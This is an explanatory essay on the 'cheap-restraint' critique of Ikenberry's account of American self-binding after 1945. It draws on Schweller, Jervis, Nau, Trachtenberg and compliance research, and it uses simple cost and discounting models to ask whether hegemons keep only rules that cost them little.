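# The cheap-restraint critique: do hegemons accept only the constraints they can afford?

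## American self-binding after 1945 and the objection that it was cheap

A hegemon is a state so much stronger than the others that it can largely set the rules they live under. The United States reached that position at the end of the Second World War, and between 1944 and 1951 it led the founding of international organisations and alliances whose rules, at least on paper, applied to it too. A strong state practises self-binding when it places its own power under rules or institutions to reassure weaker states. The best-known account of the American case is *After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry. He argues that the restraint was real, that it persuaded weaker states to accept American leadership, and that it helps explain why the arrangement survived the end of the Cold War.

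According to the cheap-restraint critique, the United States gave up very little. Its governments kept the rules where the rules matched what they wanted anyway. If so, their record is poor evidence of how a hegemon behaves when a rule blocks something it badly wants. The same doubt applies to an AI leader, meaning the state or company with the most capable AI systems. Others may have to decide whether to rely on its promises of restraint before it has given up anything to keep them. If the American record shows only that the powerful keep promises when they lose little by doing so, it gives no reason to trust such a promise when the leader would gain most by breaking it.

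### Why weaker states fear a strong one

No government stands above states to protect one from another, so a weak state has to look after its own survival. It cannot be sure what a much stronger state will do in five years, whatever that state's leaders say today. Kenneth Waltz, the leading "structural realist" theorist of international relations, concluded that weaker states will tend to join forces against the strongest one (what political scientists call balancing), since "it is the stronger side that threatens them".

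In February 1948 George Kennan, then head of policy planning at the State Department, wrote that the United States had about 50 per cent of the world's wealth and 6.3 per cent of its population, and that the real task was to find a pattern of relationships that would preserve the disparity. Ikenberry (2001) quotes the memorandum in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* and reads it as a plan to keep American advantages without provoking resistance. American self-interest was therefore part of his account from early on, not something his critics discovered.

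Weaker states had reason to fear both domination and abandonment by the hegemon. It might use its strength to win every dispute over who gets what, or it might go home and leave them exposed to someone worse. For many governments in the 1940s, abandonment was the more pressing worry, partly because an ocean separated them from the United States and partly because the Americans had already left once, after the First World War. According to the British official Oliver Franks, when the American secretary of state, George Marshall, announced aid for Europe in June 1947, the first thought of the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, was that the Americans were going to stay, rather than about the money.

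Promising to stay is different from promising to hold back, and only the latter is restraint in the sense that matters here. In *The Rules-Based International Order*, the Cold War historian Marc Trachtenberg (2025) accepts that NATO made the American commitment to Europe more solid than a unilateral pledge would have been, but denies that it did much to stop the United States from using its power to get its way. Evidence that the alliance calmed Bevin's fear therefore does little to show whether it constrained the United States.

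### Ikenberry's bargain

Ikenberry starts with the winner of a great war, which has gained what he calls a windfall of power. The old order is in ruins, the winner's rivals are exhausted, and for a while it can shape almost anything. It can dominate the other states, walk away, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they will support willingly. To build such an order, it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

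A hegemon practices what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint when it accepts limits on how it uses its power. He compares this to a constitution. The winner of an election takes office but may not confiscate the losers' property or cancel the next vote, and because the stakes are limited, the losers can accept the result. He argues that an international order works similarly to the extent that its institutions "limit the returns to power".

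Weaker states accept the order and stop looking for ways to resist it. Ikenberry admits that this is a puzzle, because if the hegemon will eventually decline, weaker states might do better to wait and negotiate then. He answers that when the gap in power is very large, the present danger matters more to them than the better terms they might get later, and the hegemon also has more to offer. It can give up some gains now in return for an order that still favours it later.

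Institutions are supposed to make the bargain hard to undo. Once governments have built joint headquarters, permanent staffs and routines of consultation around an agreement, replacing it gets harder every year. Ikenberry thinks democracies do this best, because outsiders can see what a democracy plans to do and argue with it beforehand. *The nature and sources of liberal international order* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 1999) uses the term "co-binding" for states locking one another into institutions, and stresses how many points of access Washington's divided government offered allied diplomats. Ikenberry says Britain tried something similar in 1815 and failed, mainly because the autocracies around it could not make binding commitments. He attributes the failure of Woodrow Wilson's attempt in 1919 to something closer to bad luck and bad judgement. The settlement after 1945 comes nearest to the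 model, though he says none fits it completely.

Its main institutions were these:

- The United Nations (1945) is a general organisation for peace and security, in whose Security Council the United States and four other powers each hold a veto.
- The Bretton Woods bodies take their name from the New Hampshire resort where delegates designed them in 1944: the International Monetary Fund, which oversaw a system of more or less fixed exchange rates, and the World Bank, which lent for reconstruction and development.
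- The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (1947) gave governments a framework for negotiating lower trade barriers.
- NATO (1949) is a mutual defence pact between North American and European states, with joint military planning and an integrated command.
- The security treaty with Japan (1951) and similar pacts in Asia tied individual countries to the United States one at a time.

The detailed terms of the postwar order favoured strong states. Ikenberry himself writes that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible", and in *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) he lists the devices: escape clauses, weighted voting, opt-outs and vetoes. Any self-binding also covered only part of American conduct. Ikenberry adds that the rule-based part of the order mostly concerned relations with Western Europe. In East Asia the United States dealt with each ally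 separately. In much of the rest of the world it worked through client rulers such as the shah of Iran and the Somoza family in Nicaragua, and in some places through what he calls old-style imperial domination.

Ikenberry's main evidence that the bargain mattered is that it lasted. Many realists expected the Western alliances to loosen once the Soviet threat had gone. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that they had overlooked the binding effect of institutions. He concedes that the alliances' survival during the Cold War is hard to interpret, because fear of the Soviet Union gave the allies a separate reason to stay together, so he relies more on the decade after the Cold War. But durability is evidence of how much the members, including the United States, value the arrangement, not of how much the United States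 gave up for it. An order may last because its leader keeps making sacrifices for it, or because the leader has never had to sacrifice much.

### What restraint costs

To tell those two possibilities apart, we need to measure what a state gives up when a rule applies, compared with what it would have done without the rule. This comparison is difficult because nobody observes what the state would have done. It is also why political scientists distinguish the depth of an agreement (how far it moves a state from what it would otherwise have done) from mere compliance.

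Suppose a landlord who owns most of the flats in a small town promises her tenants never to raise rents by more than 3 per cent a year. If the market would bear only 2 per cent, the promise is cheap restraint. It costs her next to nothing, because she would have acted in much the same way anyway. If the market would bear 5 per cent, she loses rent each year, but her tenants stay longer, look after the flats and do not lobby the council for rent control. Her restraint is affordable because she reckons these benefits are worth more to her than the lost rent. If her other businesses then fail and only doubling the rents would save her from bankruptcy, keeping her promise becomes costly restraint, since no amount of goodwill from the tenants will repay her for it.

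Let *c* be the cost of keeping a rule on some occasion and *v* the value to the state of keeping the arrangement going. Restraint is cheap when *c* is close to zero, affordable when 0 < *c* < *v*, and costly when *c* > *v*. Core stakes are the interests that a state's leaders rank above the value of keeping the rule, such as survival or military primacy. When these interests are at stake, leaders judge that *c* exceeds *v*.

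Neither quantity is fixed. As an alliance becomes more useful, *v* rises, and some interests that would once have justified breaking the rules no longer do. But a single breach may not end the arrangement, particularly if the other members have no alternative, and then the hegemon risks only a fraction of *v* by cheating.

### Three strengths of the objection

In its most sweeping form, the critique holds that all American restraint was cheap because the rules required the United States to give up nothing. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) doubts whether interlocking institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power, which points in this direction, as does much of what Trachtenberg writes about NATO. Trachtenberg accepts that American governments did not always get what they wanted. They failed to impose rapid West German rearmament on their allies in late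 1950, and they had to accept an alternative to the European Defence Community, which the Eisenhower administration strongly favored, when France refused to ratify its treaty in 1954. But he attributes this restraint to the political weight of the Europeans, whom the United States needed against the Soviet Union with or without a treaty. If he is right, the alliance's rules added little to a restraint that circumstances had already imposed.

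This claim is too strong if it covers every rule, and Trachtenberg's own account of monetary history provides evidence against it. Under the Bretton Woods system, other governments could exchange their surplus dollars for American gold. The main European currencies became freely convertible at the end of 1958, and the Nixon administration stopped the exchange of dollars for gold in August 1971. Between those dates, the United States could not ignore its payments deficits, and it restricted capital outflows to contain them. A country outside the system would not have had to carry this burden in the same form.

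A more moderate critic says that the United States gave something up by accepting the rules but gained more in return. Much evidence supports this. By Ikenberry's own account, the United States gave its partners security guarantees and access to its markets and technology, and got diplomatic, economic and logistical support in return. It also benefited from issuing the world's main reserve currency, which let Washington run up debts and print money for foreign wars or domestic programmes while other countries did much of the adjusting. Charles de Gaulle complained bitterly about this in the 1960s.

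This may not be an objection to Ikenberry, though, because he treats restraint as an investment. He describes a "paradox of power", by which a strong state can increase its influence by voluntarily limiting how it uses its strength. Saying that the United States came out ahead therefore restates his thesis. The restraint he describes is better called affordable than cheap, since an investment requires giving something up at the time. The moderate critic does have a fair point about how far the bargain can be trusted. If the hegemon keeps the rules because they benefit it, its partners should expect it to stop when they no longer do, unless the institutions have by then become too hard to leave.

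Ikenberry has given ground on that last possibility. In 2011 he distinguished two versions of his earlier claim. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself so tightly into alliances and institutions that it could no longer get out. In the weaker version, a president could try to get out but would not want to and would suffer for it. The George W. Bush administration did try to get out. Ikenberry suggests that it may well have suffered for this, and notes that it retreated in its last years. That supports part of the weaker claim, but because this claim rests on weighing gains against losses, his position is very close to the moderate critic's.

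The narrower version of the objection is harder to refute and remains a serious challenge to the theory. It holds that no rule changes a hegemon's conduct when core stakes are involved. Decades of good behaviour on tariffs and exchange rates are consistent with it, because no state's survival depended on them. The nearest thing to a test in Trachtenberg's account is the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, when the Western powers feared losing access to their sectors of a city deep inside East Germany. The United States consulted Britain and France and set up a joint planning staff with them. It was also ready to act alone if they would not act, and had long maintained a separate American military command in Europe for that purpose, because officials believed that NATO's integrated command would not by itself allow unilateral action.

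This evidence is suggestive, but it supports both sides. American planners evidently made sure that no alliance procedure could stop them where the stakes were highest, as the critique predicts. But their need for a second chain of command suggests they thought the first could hold them back. The United States also didn't break a rule over Berlin, because it had arranged matters so that no rule applied.

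The core-stakes version also risks being circular. If core stakes are whatever leaders value more than the rule, leaders will break the rule to protect them, and no history could show otherwise. The claim is testable only if someone names the stakes beforehand (survival and military primacy are the usual candidates) and then looks for occasions when a rule conflicted with them. It also leaves open whether leaders are always free to act on their own ranking. A president may decide that an interest outweighs a treaty, but Congress, the courts or an ally whose bases he needs may refuse to go along.

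## Can an institution restrain a state strong enough to ignore it?

Since *After Victory* came out, political scientists have argued about whether international institutions can restrain a state with the power to ignore them. Congress, the courts and allies may hold a president back, but Ikenberry's bargain depends on international institutions providing some of the restraint.

### Schweller's dilemma

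Schweller stated the central objection in his 2001 review of the book and defended it the next year against two other political scientists, Robert Jervis of Columbia University and Henry Nau of George Washington University. *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), a dozen pages of letters by the three, contains most of the arguments that matter here.

Schweller objected that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". In his view, a strong state that controls an institution can use it to bind weaker members while staying free itself, but an institution independent of that state has no means of making it do anything.

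NATO's command illustrates the problem. During the Berlin crisis, the American general Lauris Norstad commanded both NATO's forces and the American forces in Europe. A command run by an American general was unlikely to obstruct American policy, and one that Washington did not control would have had few means of doing so.

Schweller's dilemma works well against a strong sense of "bind", in which the hegemon cannot do what the rule forbids. But Ikenberry needs only the claim that breaking the rule harms the hegemon more than it would have without the institution. An institution can increase that harm without having any power of its own, if its rules give the other members something they can do. Under Bretton Woods, the right to exchange dollars for gold had this effect because Fort Knox did not hold enough gold for every government to use it. Washington put heavy pressure on West Germany to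 keep its dollars but, as Trachtenberg points out, could not be sure that France would do the same. So the rule did constrain the United States, but only as far as the other members were independent enough to use it. Where every other member depends on the hegemon for protection, the dilemma still applies in full.

If institutions did not bind the United States, Schweller must explain why its allies did not turn against it after the Soviet Union collapsed. He argues that they trusted American intentions because the industrial democracies shared goals and values, and because the United States had little history of imperialism or greedy expansion. In his view, the institutions lasted because relations were already peaceful, and Ikenberry has cause and effect backwards.

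This is perhaps the purest form of the cheap-restraint critique. A government with no wish to dominate its allies gives up nothing by promising not to, so *c*, what it loses by keeping the rule, is close to zero. The allies may have been right to feel safe, but they were safe because of the character of American governments. The rules would have offered little protection against a government of a different character.

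### When the stakes are high

Later realist critics have concentrated on the occasions when a weak state most needs the rules to hold. They accept that a strong state loses something by breaking an agreement, since other states may be less willing to cooperate with it and a norm it has weakened may no longer restrain its rivals. But when a state is deciding whether to fight a major war, coerce an ally or start a crippling trade war, those losses may look small beside the expected gains. They also come later, and governments generally care less about later losses than about immediate gains.

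A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose the arrangement is worth *b* to the hegemon every year from next year onwards, and its leaders value a benefit that is a year away at δ times the same benefit today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Then the value today of keeping the arrangement going is

*v* = *b*δ + *b*δ² + *b*δ³ + … = *b*δ / (1 − δ).

If δ is 0.9, *v* is 9*b*, but if δ is 0.75, *v* is only 3*b*. Suppose keeping a rule on one particular occasion means giving up 5*b*. Patient leaders will keep it, while impatient leaders will break it, even though the rule, the alliance and the yearly benefit are the same for both. A weak state that relies on the rule is therefore also relying on the patience of whoever governs the hegemon at the time.

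Weak states might join such an arrangement anyway. An alliance can leave a small country more exposed to its protector and still be worth having if it protects the country well enough against a more dangerous neighbour, or if the country has no alternative. Ikenberry treats the willingness of weaker states to accept American leadership as a sign that the restraint reassured them, but we would expect the same willingness if they had no faith in the restraint and were more afraid of someone else.

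The critics point to Britain and France, which could have relied on binding after the war and chose not to. Both worried about what West Germany might do once it had recovered. One option, which Kennan favoured, was to tie it into a purely European institution. The British and French doubted that such an institution could hold a rearmed Germany, so they wanted American power on the continent instead. The example is imperfect, since West Germany was no hegemon and they soon had the Soviet Union to worry about as well, but these were still two governments that knew a good deal about institutions and did not want to depend on one when their survival was at stake.

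John Mearsheimer, a critic of liberal internationalism whom Trachtenberg singles out, holds that the Cold War order rested on realist logic. If he is right, the United States treated its allies with some care because it needed them against the Soviet Union, and it would have done so under almost any set of rules. This explanation fits the decades before 1989 fairly well but the 1990s less well, because the alliances outlasted the Soviet threat. Ikenberry relies heavily on that decade for this reason. Realists need another explanation for those years, and Schweller's appeal to benign intentions is one candidate.

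### Jervis on what happens before the decision

Jervis agrees with Schweller that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided that their interests require them to break the rules. But he objects that Schweller looks only at the moment of decision. By then, Jervis argues, the institution may have been shaping for decades what the leaders want, what they are able to do and who will object if they do it.

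Jervis's example for capabilities comes from Jeffrey Legro's research on chemical weapons in the Second World War. Military organisations in Britain, Germany and the United States disliked these weapons and neglected them between the wars. Political leaders therefore found gas a much less attractive option than they would have if their armed forces had spent the 1930s preparing for it, and no general had to overrule a leader who was eager to use it. Jervis admits that this example comes from inside states, where we should expect institutions to be stronger, but he thinks international institutions can work in the same way.

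Institutions can also create constituencies for themselves. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lowered tariffs, and the resulting increase in trade built domestic support for more trade. It also got governments used to a mild form of international adjudication. Jervis thinks this prepared the way for the World Trade Organization, a much stronger body that its members might not have accepted in 1947.

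Habit can also restrain a state, as can the slow process by which officials come to see some policies as normal. Jervis's most surprising evidence comes from Mikhail Suslov, the Soviet Communist Party's chief ideologist and a hardliner. In December 1981 he told the Politburo in private that Soviet troops could not go into Poland, because the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace that it could no longer change its position. This is weaker evidence for Jervis than it looks, because Suslov was talking about Soviet diplomacy in general rather than about an institution, and an argument that one man makes in a meeting may not be the reason for the decision.

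Jervis's point can be put in terms of *c* and *v*, using the landlord who promised to limit her rent increases. After twenty years, she has never hired the lawyers she would need to evict people, her building manager is friendly with half the tenants, and she likes her reputation for fairness. Doubling the rents would now bring in less money and cause her more trouble than in the first year. Her restraint is cheap now because she has kept her promise, but someone who looked only at this year's accounts would miss that cause.

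This shows that the definition of cost is ambiguous. "Without the rule" could mean that the United States drops the rule tomorrow, or that it never had the rule. Schweller uses the first comparison and Jervis the second. The same act of restraint can have a very small cost by Schweller's measure and a very large one by Jervis's, so showing that American leaders did not want to break a rule in 1985 does not by itself show that the rule made no difference.

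This does little to rescue Ikenberry's argument where core stakes are concerned. Jervis says that habit is a weak force when vital interests are involved, and that constituencies are unlikely to prevail if an issue is crucial and the top leaders have strong convictions. He thinks that the power and insularity of the United States let it resist much of the socialising effect, and that this helps explain why Schweller is more convincing than Ikenberry. But he allows that an institution that could not prevent a war in a crisis might keep relations good enough that the crisis never comes. Such an institution would reduce how often a hegemon's core stakes conflict with a rule, without changing what the hegemon does when they do.

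Jervis's best international example also has a problem. He thinks NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group, a committee in which the allies consult on nuclear policy, are much of the reason Germany has no nuclear weapons, because they met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. In Trachtenberg's account, the United States made West Germany accept non-nuclear status in 1963 as part of a tacit understanding with the Soviet Union, which in return would live with the status quo in Europe, especially around Berlin. American troops then had to stay because the Germans could not fully defend themselves. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Jervis agrees that the policy was essentially American and says only that it would probably have failed without NATO. But then the example shows an institution helping its strongest member restrain a weaker one, which nobody in this debate doubts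 is possible.

### Nau's charge and Schweller's answer

Nau agrees with Schweller that Ikenberry overstates what institutions do, but he thinks Schweller's own explanation is not a realist one. Realists, including Schweller, hold that great powers tend to expand when they can, and after the Cold War nobody could stop the United States from expanding. A realist should therefore predict that it would throw off its restraints and that its allies would be nervous. Schweller instead explains the calm by shared values and trust, which realists usually discount.

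Nau prefers to make these causes explicit. He calls them identity, meaning the standards a country uses to decide when force is legitimate, beginning with force at home. When two countries have similar standards, each is less suspicious of the other's army, even if one army is much bigger. He thinks this is why the democracies of Western Europe don't feel threatened by American military power.

Nau makes a similar complaint about Ikenberry, who finds that binding orders are most likely where power is very unequal and the states involved are democracies. Nau argues that inequality and democracy then explain most of the outcome, and institutions explain less. The Soviet Union also made extensive use of institutions in Eastern Europe, including the Warsaw Pact, but the result was not a constitutional order. The existence of many committees and joint commands is therefore weak evidence that the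 dominant state accepts any limits.

In his letter, Nau agrees that institutions cannot be both independent and able to bind a strong state, yet he writes that the United States still restrains its power through binding institutions. Schweller points out this tension and asks whether the country's record is that of a bound hegemon. Since the end of the Cold War, he writes, the United States had rushed to enlarge NATO and had sent troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and two wars in the Balkans. It had forces in Afghanistan and might soon be fighting in Iraq again. Schweller also denies that identity explains much. The United States was a liberal democracy whether it was isolationist or not and whether it was protectionist or promoted free trade, and it has supported dictatorships whenever that suited it. In his view, a country's national interest results from a political process, and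 "identity" is too murky a concept to use to predict the outcome.

The list is in tension with his earlier claim that the allies felt safe because the United States had so little history of expansion. He could reconcile the two by saying that none of these operations threatened a member of the Western alliance. But then the list shows how freely the United States acted outside the alliance and offers little evidence of how it treated its allies, and Ikenberry claims that most of the binding took place within the alliance.

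Schweller's remark about the political process also helps Jervis more than Schweller seems to notice. If the national interest emerges from a domestic contest, it depends on who takes part and how strong they are. The participants include exporters who owe their markets to a trade agreement and officials who have spent their careers in an alliance. Schweller can reply that these people lose when the stakes are high enough, and Jervis would mostly agree. But when the stakes are lower, Schweller has given up the idea that a state knows its interests before it consults the rules.

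### What the archives add

The arguments so far are mostly about what institutions could do in principle. Trachtenberg uses the diplomatic record and economic historians' work to argue that the postwar institutions did less than Ikenberry and others claim.

He begins with what American leaders wanted. In May 1942 Franklin Roosevelt told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and possibly China should police the world after the war, and that every other country, including France, should disarm. A country that threatened the peace would be blockaded and, if it still refused to comply, bombed. Under this plan four great powers would bind everyone else, which is far from a victor choosing to limit itself. The plan weakens Ikenberry's argument less than one might expect, because he knows about it, NATO grew out of later circumstances,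 and an institution can restrain a state whose leaders never set out to restrain themselves.

Trachtenberg argues that the allies' political weight limited Washington more than the NATO treaty did. He also considers de Gaulle's view that the alliance helped the United States dominate Europe by disguising its domination. He doubts this, since everyone could see how dependent Western Europe was. He thinks NATO gave some allies more room to disagree, because a country such as France could quarrel with Washington without much fear that the Americans would leave.

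That last observation partly supports Ikenberry, because even a mere promise to stay takes away the threat to leave. If the United States could not credibly threaten to go home unless the French did as it asked, it had lost one of its best means of coercing them. The effect was uneven, however, because West Germany was on the front line and could not take the same risks. Trachtenberg thinks that when Europeans deferred to Washington against their own judgement, they did so from fear of what it might do if they refused.

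He is harsher on the economic institutions. He says that the trade agreement of 1947 was at first hardly an institution, and he cites the economic historian Douglas Irwin, who concluded in 1995 that it had not led to particularly rapid trade liberalisation in its first decade. This counts against any version of Jervis's account of trade in which the effects come quickly, though Jervis was describing a process that took almost fifty years. The Bretton Woods monetary system came into full operation only when the postwar boom was already well under way, and the world economy did not open up much while it lasted. Imports and exports together rose from 22.45 per cent of world output in 1960 to 23.75 per cent in 1969. After the system collapsed, the figure climbed to 61.49 per cent in 2008.

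Those numbers should be read with care, because many other things changed after 1971, and the oil price rises of the 1970s alone would have increased the value of trade relative to output. Trachtenberg is also asking whether the monetary system did any good, which is a different question from Schweller's, since a rule can do harm and still restrain the state that keeps it. American officials disliked having to consider the balance of payments when they made decisions about troops abroad or the economy at home, and Trachtenberg writes that they came to see the system as a kind of straitjacket. If he is right about that, an institution did restrain the hegemon for a while, and the dispute is about how long a hegemon will tolerate being restrained.

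### A version of the critique that could be wrong

Schweller complains that Jervis's argument is very difficult to disprove. If a state breaks the rules, Jervis can always say that states would have broken them more often without the institution. The complaint is fair, but the cheap-restraint critique has the same weakness. If the United States keeps a rule that hurts it, the critic can always say that doing so served its long-run interest. Leaders nearly always have some reason for what they do, and almost any sacrifice can be said to serve an interest in the long enough run. If every restraint that serves a long-run interest counts as cheap, then all restraint is cheap by definition and no evidence could refute the critique.

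Oddly, Schweller offers a way out by quoting a passage Jervis wrote about twenty years earlier. Jervis held that states have a "regime", meaning shared norms and expectations that affect their behaviour, only if their cooperation involves "more than the following of short-run self-interest". Someone who hands his wallet to a robber is not taking part in a regime, even if it happens every week and both of them know what to expect. Nor were the superpowers taking part in one merely by not attacking each other, because each had an obvious and immediate reason not to.

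Schweller is also bound by the standard he uses against Jervis. If restraint is real whenever it goes beyond short-run self-interest, then a hegemon that gives up something now for a later benefit has really restrained itself. Anyone who accepts this standard has to drop the claim that all American restraint required little sacrifice, and argue instead about how much the United States gave up and when it stopped doing so.

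A refutable version of the critique would therefore start by estimating what the hegemon would have done in the short run without the rule. The estimate has to rest on evidence other than the behaviour it is meant to explain, such as cabinet papers and military plans written before the rule came up, or the hegemon's conduct in similar disputes where no rule applied. The critic would then predict that, for an arrangement of a given value, the hegemon complies less often the more it has to give up to do so, and that it stops complying once a core stake named in advance is in danger. Rewriting the rule or arranging matters so that it does not apply, as American planners did over Berlin, must also count as non-compliance. Otherwise a hegemon could appear fully compliant by preventing any rule from constraining it.

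If a hegemon regularly complied despite moderate losses, that would refute the claim that the rules required nothing, but not the core-stakes version of the critique. To refute that version, we would need cases in which a hegemon accepted a serious loss to a core stake because of a rule. We would also have to rule out other explanations, such as that it lacked the means to act or that an ally it needed had refused to help. Several such cases would be hard to explain away, though a single one might be a leader's mistake.

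The critique and Jervis's view should also make different predictions about whether an institution's age matters. If institutions change preferences slowly, an old institution should restrain a hegemon better than a new one when the hegemon gives up the same amount by complying with either, measured against a state that had never had the rule. If the critics are right, the institution's age should make no difference.

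Schweller proposes a related test to compare Jervis's view with that of Robert Gilpin, a realist who held that institutions serve the hegemon that built them and weaken as rising powers challenge it. If Jervis is right, states should depart from institutional norms less and less often over time, even while the hegemon declines. If they depart more often as it declines, the slow effects Jervis describes are probably minor or illusory. The test is a good start because the result could count against either view. But it counts all members' departures together, although the question here is about the hegemon, and it gives trivial and serious breaches equal weight. The count could also fall just because governments had rewritten the rules to suit themselves.

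Critics cite the Nixon administration's decision in August 1971 to stop exchanging dollars for gold as a case of the United States leaving an arrangement that had become too expensive. They also cite the George W. Bush administration's invasion of Iraq in 2003 without the new Security Council resolution it had sought. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry himself considers how his book's arguments stand up to the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. These are demanding tests of his theory because in two of them, Iraq and Trump, the American president put pressure on the order. Either would be hard to reconcile with the strong version of his claim, that the United States could no longer get out, but both are compatible with the weaker version, that defiance has consequences, unless those consequences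 turn out to be too small to deter the next president.

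## Why a good compliance record may show little

The American decisions of 1971 and 2003 are famous partly because governments seldom defy international rules so openly. Most states appear to keep most of their treaties, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. A defender of Ikenberry could argue that if states normally keep their agreements, American restraint after 1945 needs no special explanation and we can expect it to continue.

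The best-known version of this view comes from two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On compliance* (1993). They argue that a state that falls short of a treaty often has not decided to cheat. The text may be vague, the government may lack the staff or money to carry it out, or circumstances may have changed since it signed. They therefore recommend clarifying the rule, helping the government and making everyone's conduct easier to see, and they see little use for punishment. They also think that no empirical procedure could verify the overall level of compliance, and they treat the claim that states generally comply as a working assumption rather than a finding.

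One reason for caution is that a compliance rate needs a denominator, and the political scientist Beth Simmons points out in *Compliance with International Agreements* (1998) that it is far from clear what this should be. We would have to count the occasions on which a state could have broken a rule, and most of these pass unnoticed.

A bigger problem is that a compliance rate gives every occasion the same weight. Simmons quotes the French realist Raymond Aron, who wrote that "one does not judge international law by peaceful periods and secondary problems". Chayes and Chayes cite a count of 10,189 treaties and other international agreements that the United States made between 1789 and 1979. They also cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign policy and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become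 so inconvenient that there was a serious question of whether to keep it. If the United States had broken a different agreement in each of those forty cases, it would still have kept more than 99 per cent of its agreements. Keohane was looking for interesting cases rather than trying to list every one, but he would have to have missed an enormous number to change the point.

### The school orchestra

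In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) turned this suspicion into a theory. They begin with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both districts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money.

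Her mistake is to ignore what the orchestras were playing. An orchestra that rarely rehearses can avoid embarrassment by choosing Haydn over Mahler. Similarly, governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so the treaties we observe are mostly ones that their members could keep fairly easily. This selection effect makes a high rate of compliance hard to interpret. It might mean that states will keep any agreement they make, or that they avoid making difficult ones.

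To tell the two apart, Downs and colleagues propose using the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. A treaty that limits a tariff to 30 per cent has a depth of ten percentage points if the government would have charged 40, and of zero if it would have charged 30 anyway. They suggest estimating what the government would have done from its policy at the time of signing, or by projecting the trend of earlier years, but admit that both estimates are crude.

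Depth, which measures how far a state moves, is close to *c* but not identical, because *c* measures what the move costs the state. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how the two can differ. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), Downs notes that the United States was both the largest producer of these chemicals and one of the treaty's main promoters. Its manufacturers had quickly developed substitutes, which gave firms such as DuPont a reason to lobby for a ban. American industry had to change a good deal, but the change was much cheaper than it looked. By the estimates Downs and colleagues cite, the treaty was also shallow, because it mostly formalized cuts that the polluters were already prepared to make.

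### How deep can a treaty go?

Depth matters because a deeper treaty is more tempting to break. Downs and colleagues show this with a model of two states, each of which would charge a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty. Both gain if they both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by raising its own again while the other kept to the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and since nobody can force either state to comply, a treaty survives only if cheating brings a punishment that wipes out the gain. In the model, the punishment is that both states go back to their old tariffs for a while.

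Without a treaty, each state sets its tariff at the level that suits it best, so lowering it slightly does the state almost no harm. But the state gains from a slight cut by the other side, roughly in proportion to the cut's size. The quadratic version of the model in their appendix implies that, for a small cut of size *x*, the benefit of the treaty grows roughly with *x* and the gain from cheating grows with *x*², so doubling the cut roughly doubles the benefit and quadruples the temptation to cheat.

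Suppose a cheat enjoys one period of extra gains before the other side reacts. If *B*(*x*) is what the treaty is worth to a state in each period, *G*(*x*) is the one-off gain from cheating, and the punishment lasts *N* periods, the treaty holds when

*G*(*x*) ≤ *B*(*x*) × (δ + δ² + … + δᴺ).

In the model, δ, the measure of leaders' patience, is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 per cent. A cheat then loses about 1.85 times the treaty's per-period value if punishment lasts two periods, and 19 times that value if it never ends.

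With these settings, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs two periods of punishment to hold. Larger cuts need longer punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot support a cut above 37.19 per cent. Somewhat deeper cuts would still make both states better off, but neither could trust the other to keep to them. The exact figure depends on the model's utility function and is not an estimate for any real pair of countries. Other cases also have a limit, and it is lower when leaders are less patient.

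The formula has the same structure as the earlier comparison, with the gain from cheating as *c* and the loss from endless punishment as *v*. Both rise as a treaty gets deeper, but *c* rises faster and eventually overtakes *v*. Governments that foresee this will stop deepening the treaty before *c* overtakes *v*, and their compliance record will then look excellent.

The two states in the example are equals, but a hegemon is harder to punish because it needs any one partner's market less than that partner needs the hegemon's. In arguing against sanctions, Chayes and Chayes made the related point that sanctions work best against weak countries and that only major powers can impose them alone. Downs and colleagues report that the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the trade cases it took to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade between 1974 and 1994. If the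 state that does much of the enforcing has little to fear from punishment, threats can make it comply only with fairly shallow agreements. On this theory, a hegemon's spotless record is even weaker evidence than an ordinary state's.

Weak penalties can also be deliberate. Downs suggests that the governments behind the trade agreement wanted penalties that would discourage frequent cheating but still let them cheat in a bad recession, when pressure from industries hurt by imports would make it politically difficult to comply. They couldn't predict when that would happen, and they feared that others would abuse an explicit right to break the rules on demand. So they kept the penalties light enough to accept when they needed to break the rules. If he is right, the members designed the agreement to stop constraining them as *c* rose, and the cheap-restraint critique makes the same claim about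 the postwar order in general.

### Do deep treaties carry stronger enforcement?

American arms control gives some support to the theory, because two agreements with the Soviet Union required little change to the forces each government had already planned. The interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States had none under construction and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. The SALT II treaty of 1979 reduced launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues calculate that it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent by 1985.

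Later treaties went further. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a class of weapons in Europe, and START, signed in 1991, cut nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues accept that these may be deep agreements without much enforcement. But they caution that the treaties may have changed less than they seem to, because the Soviet political system that would have built the extra weapons was disappearing. This explanation fits START reasonably well but is less convincing for the 1987 treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The American political system had not changed, although the threat that justified the missiles was shrinking.

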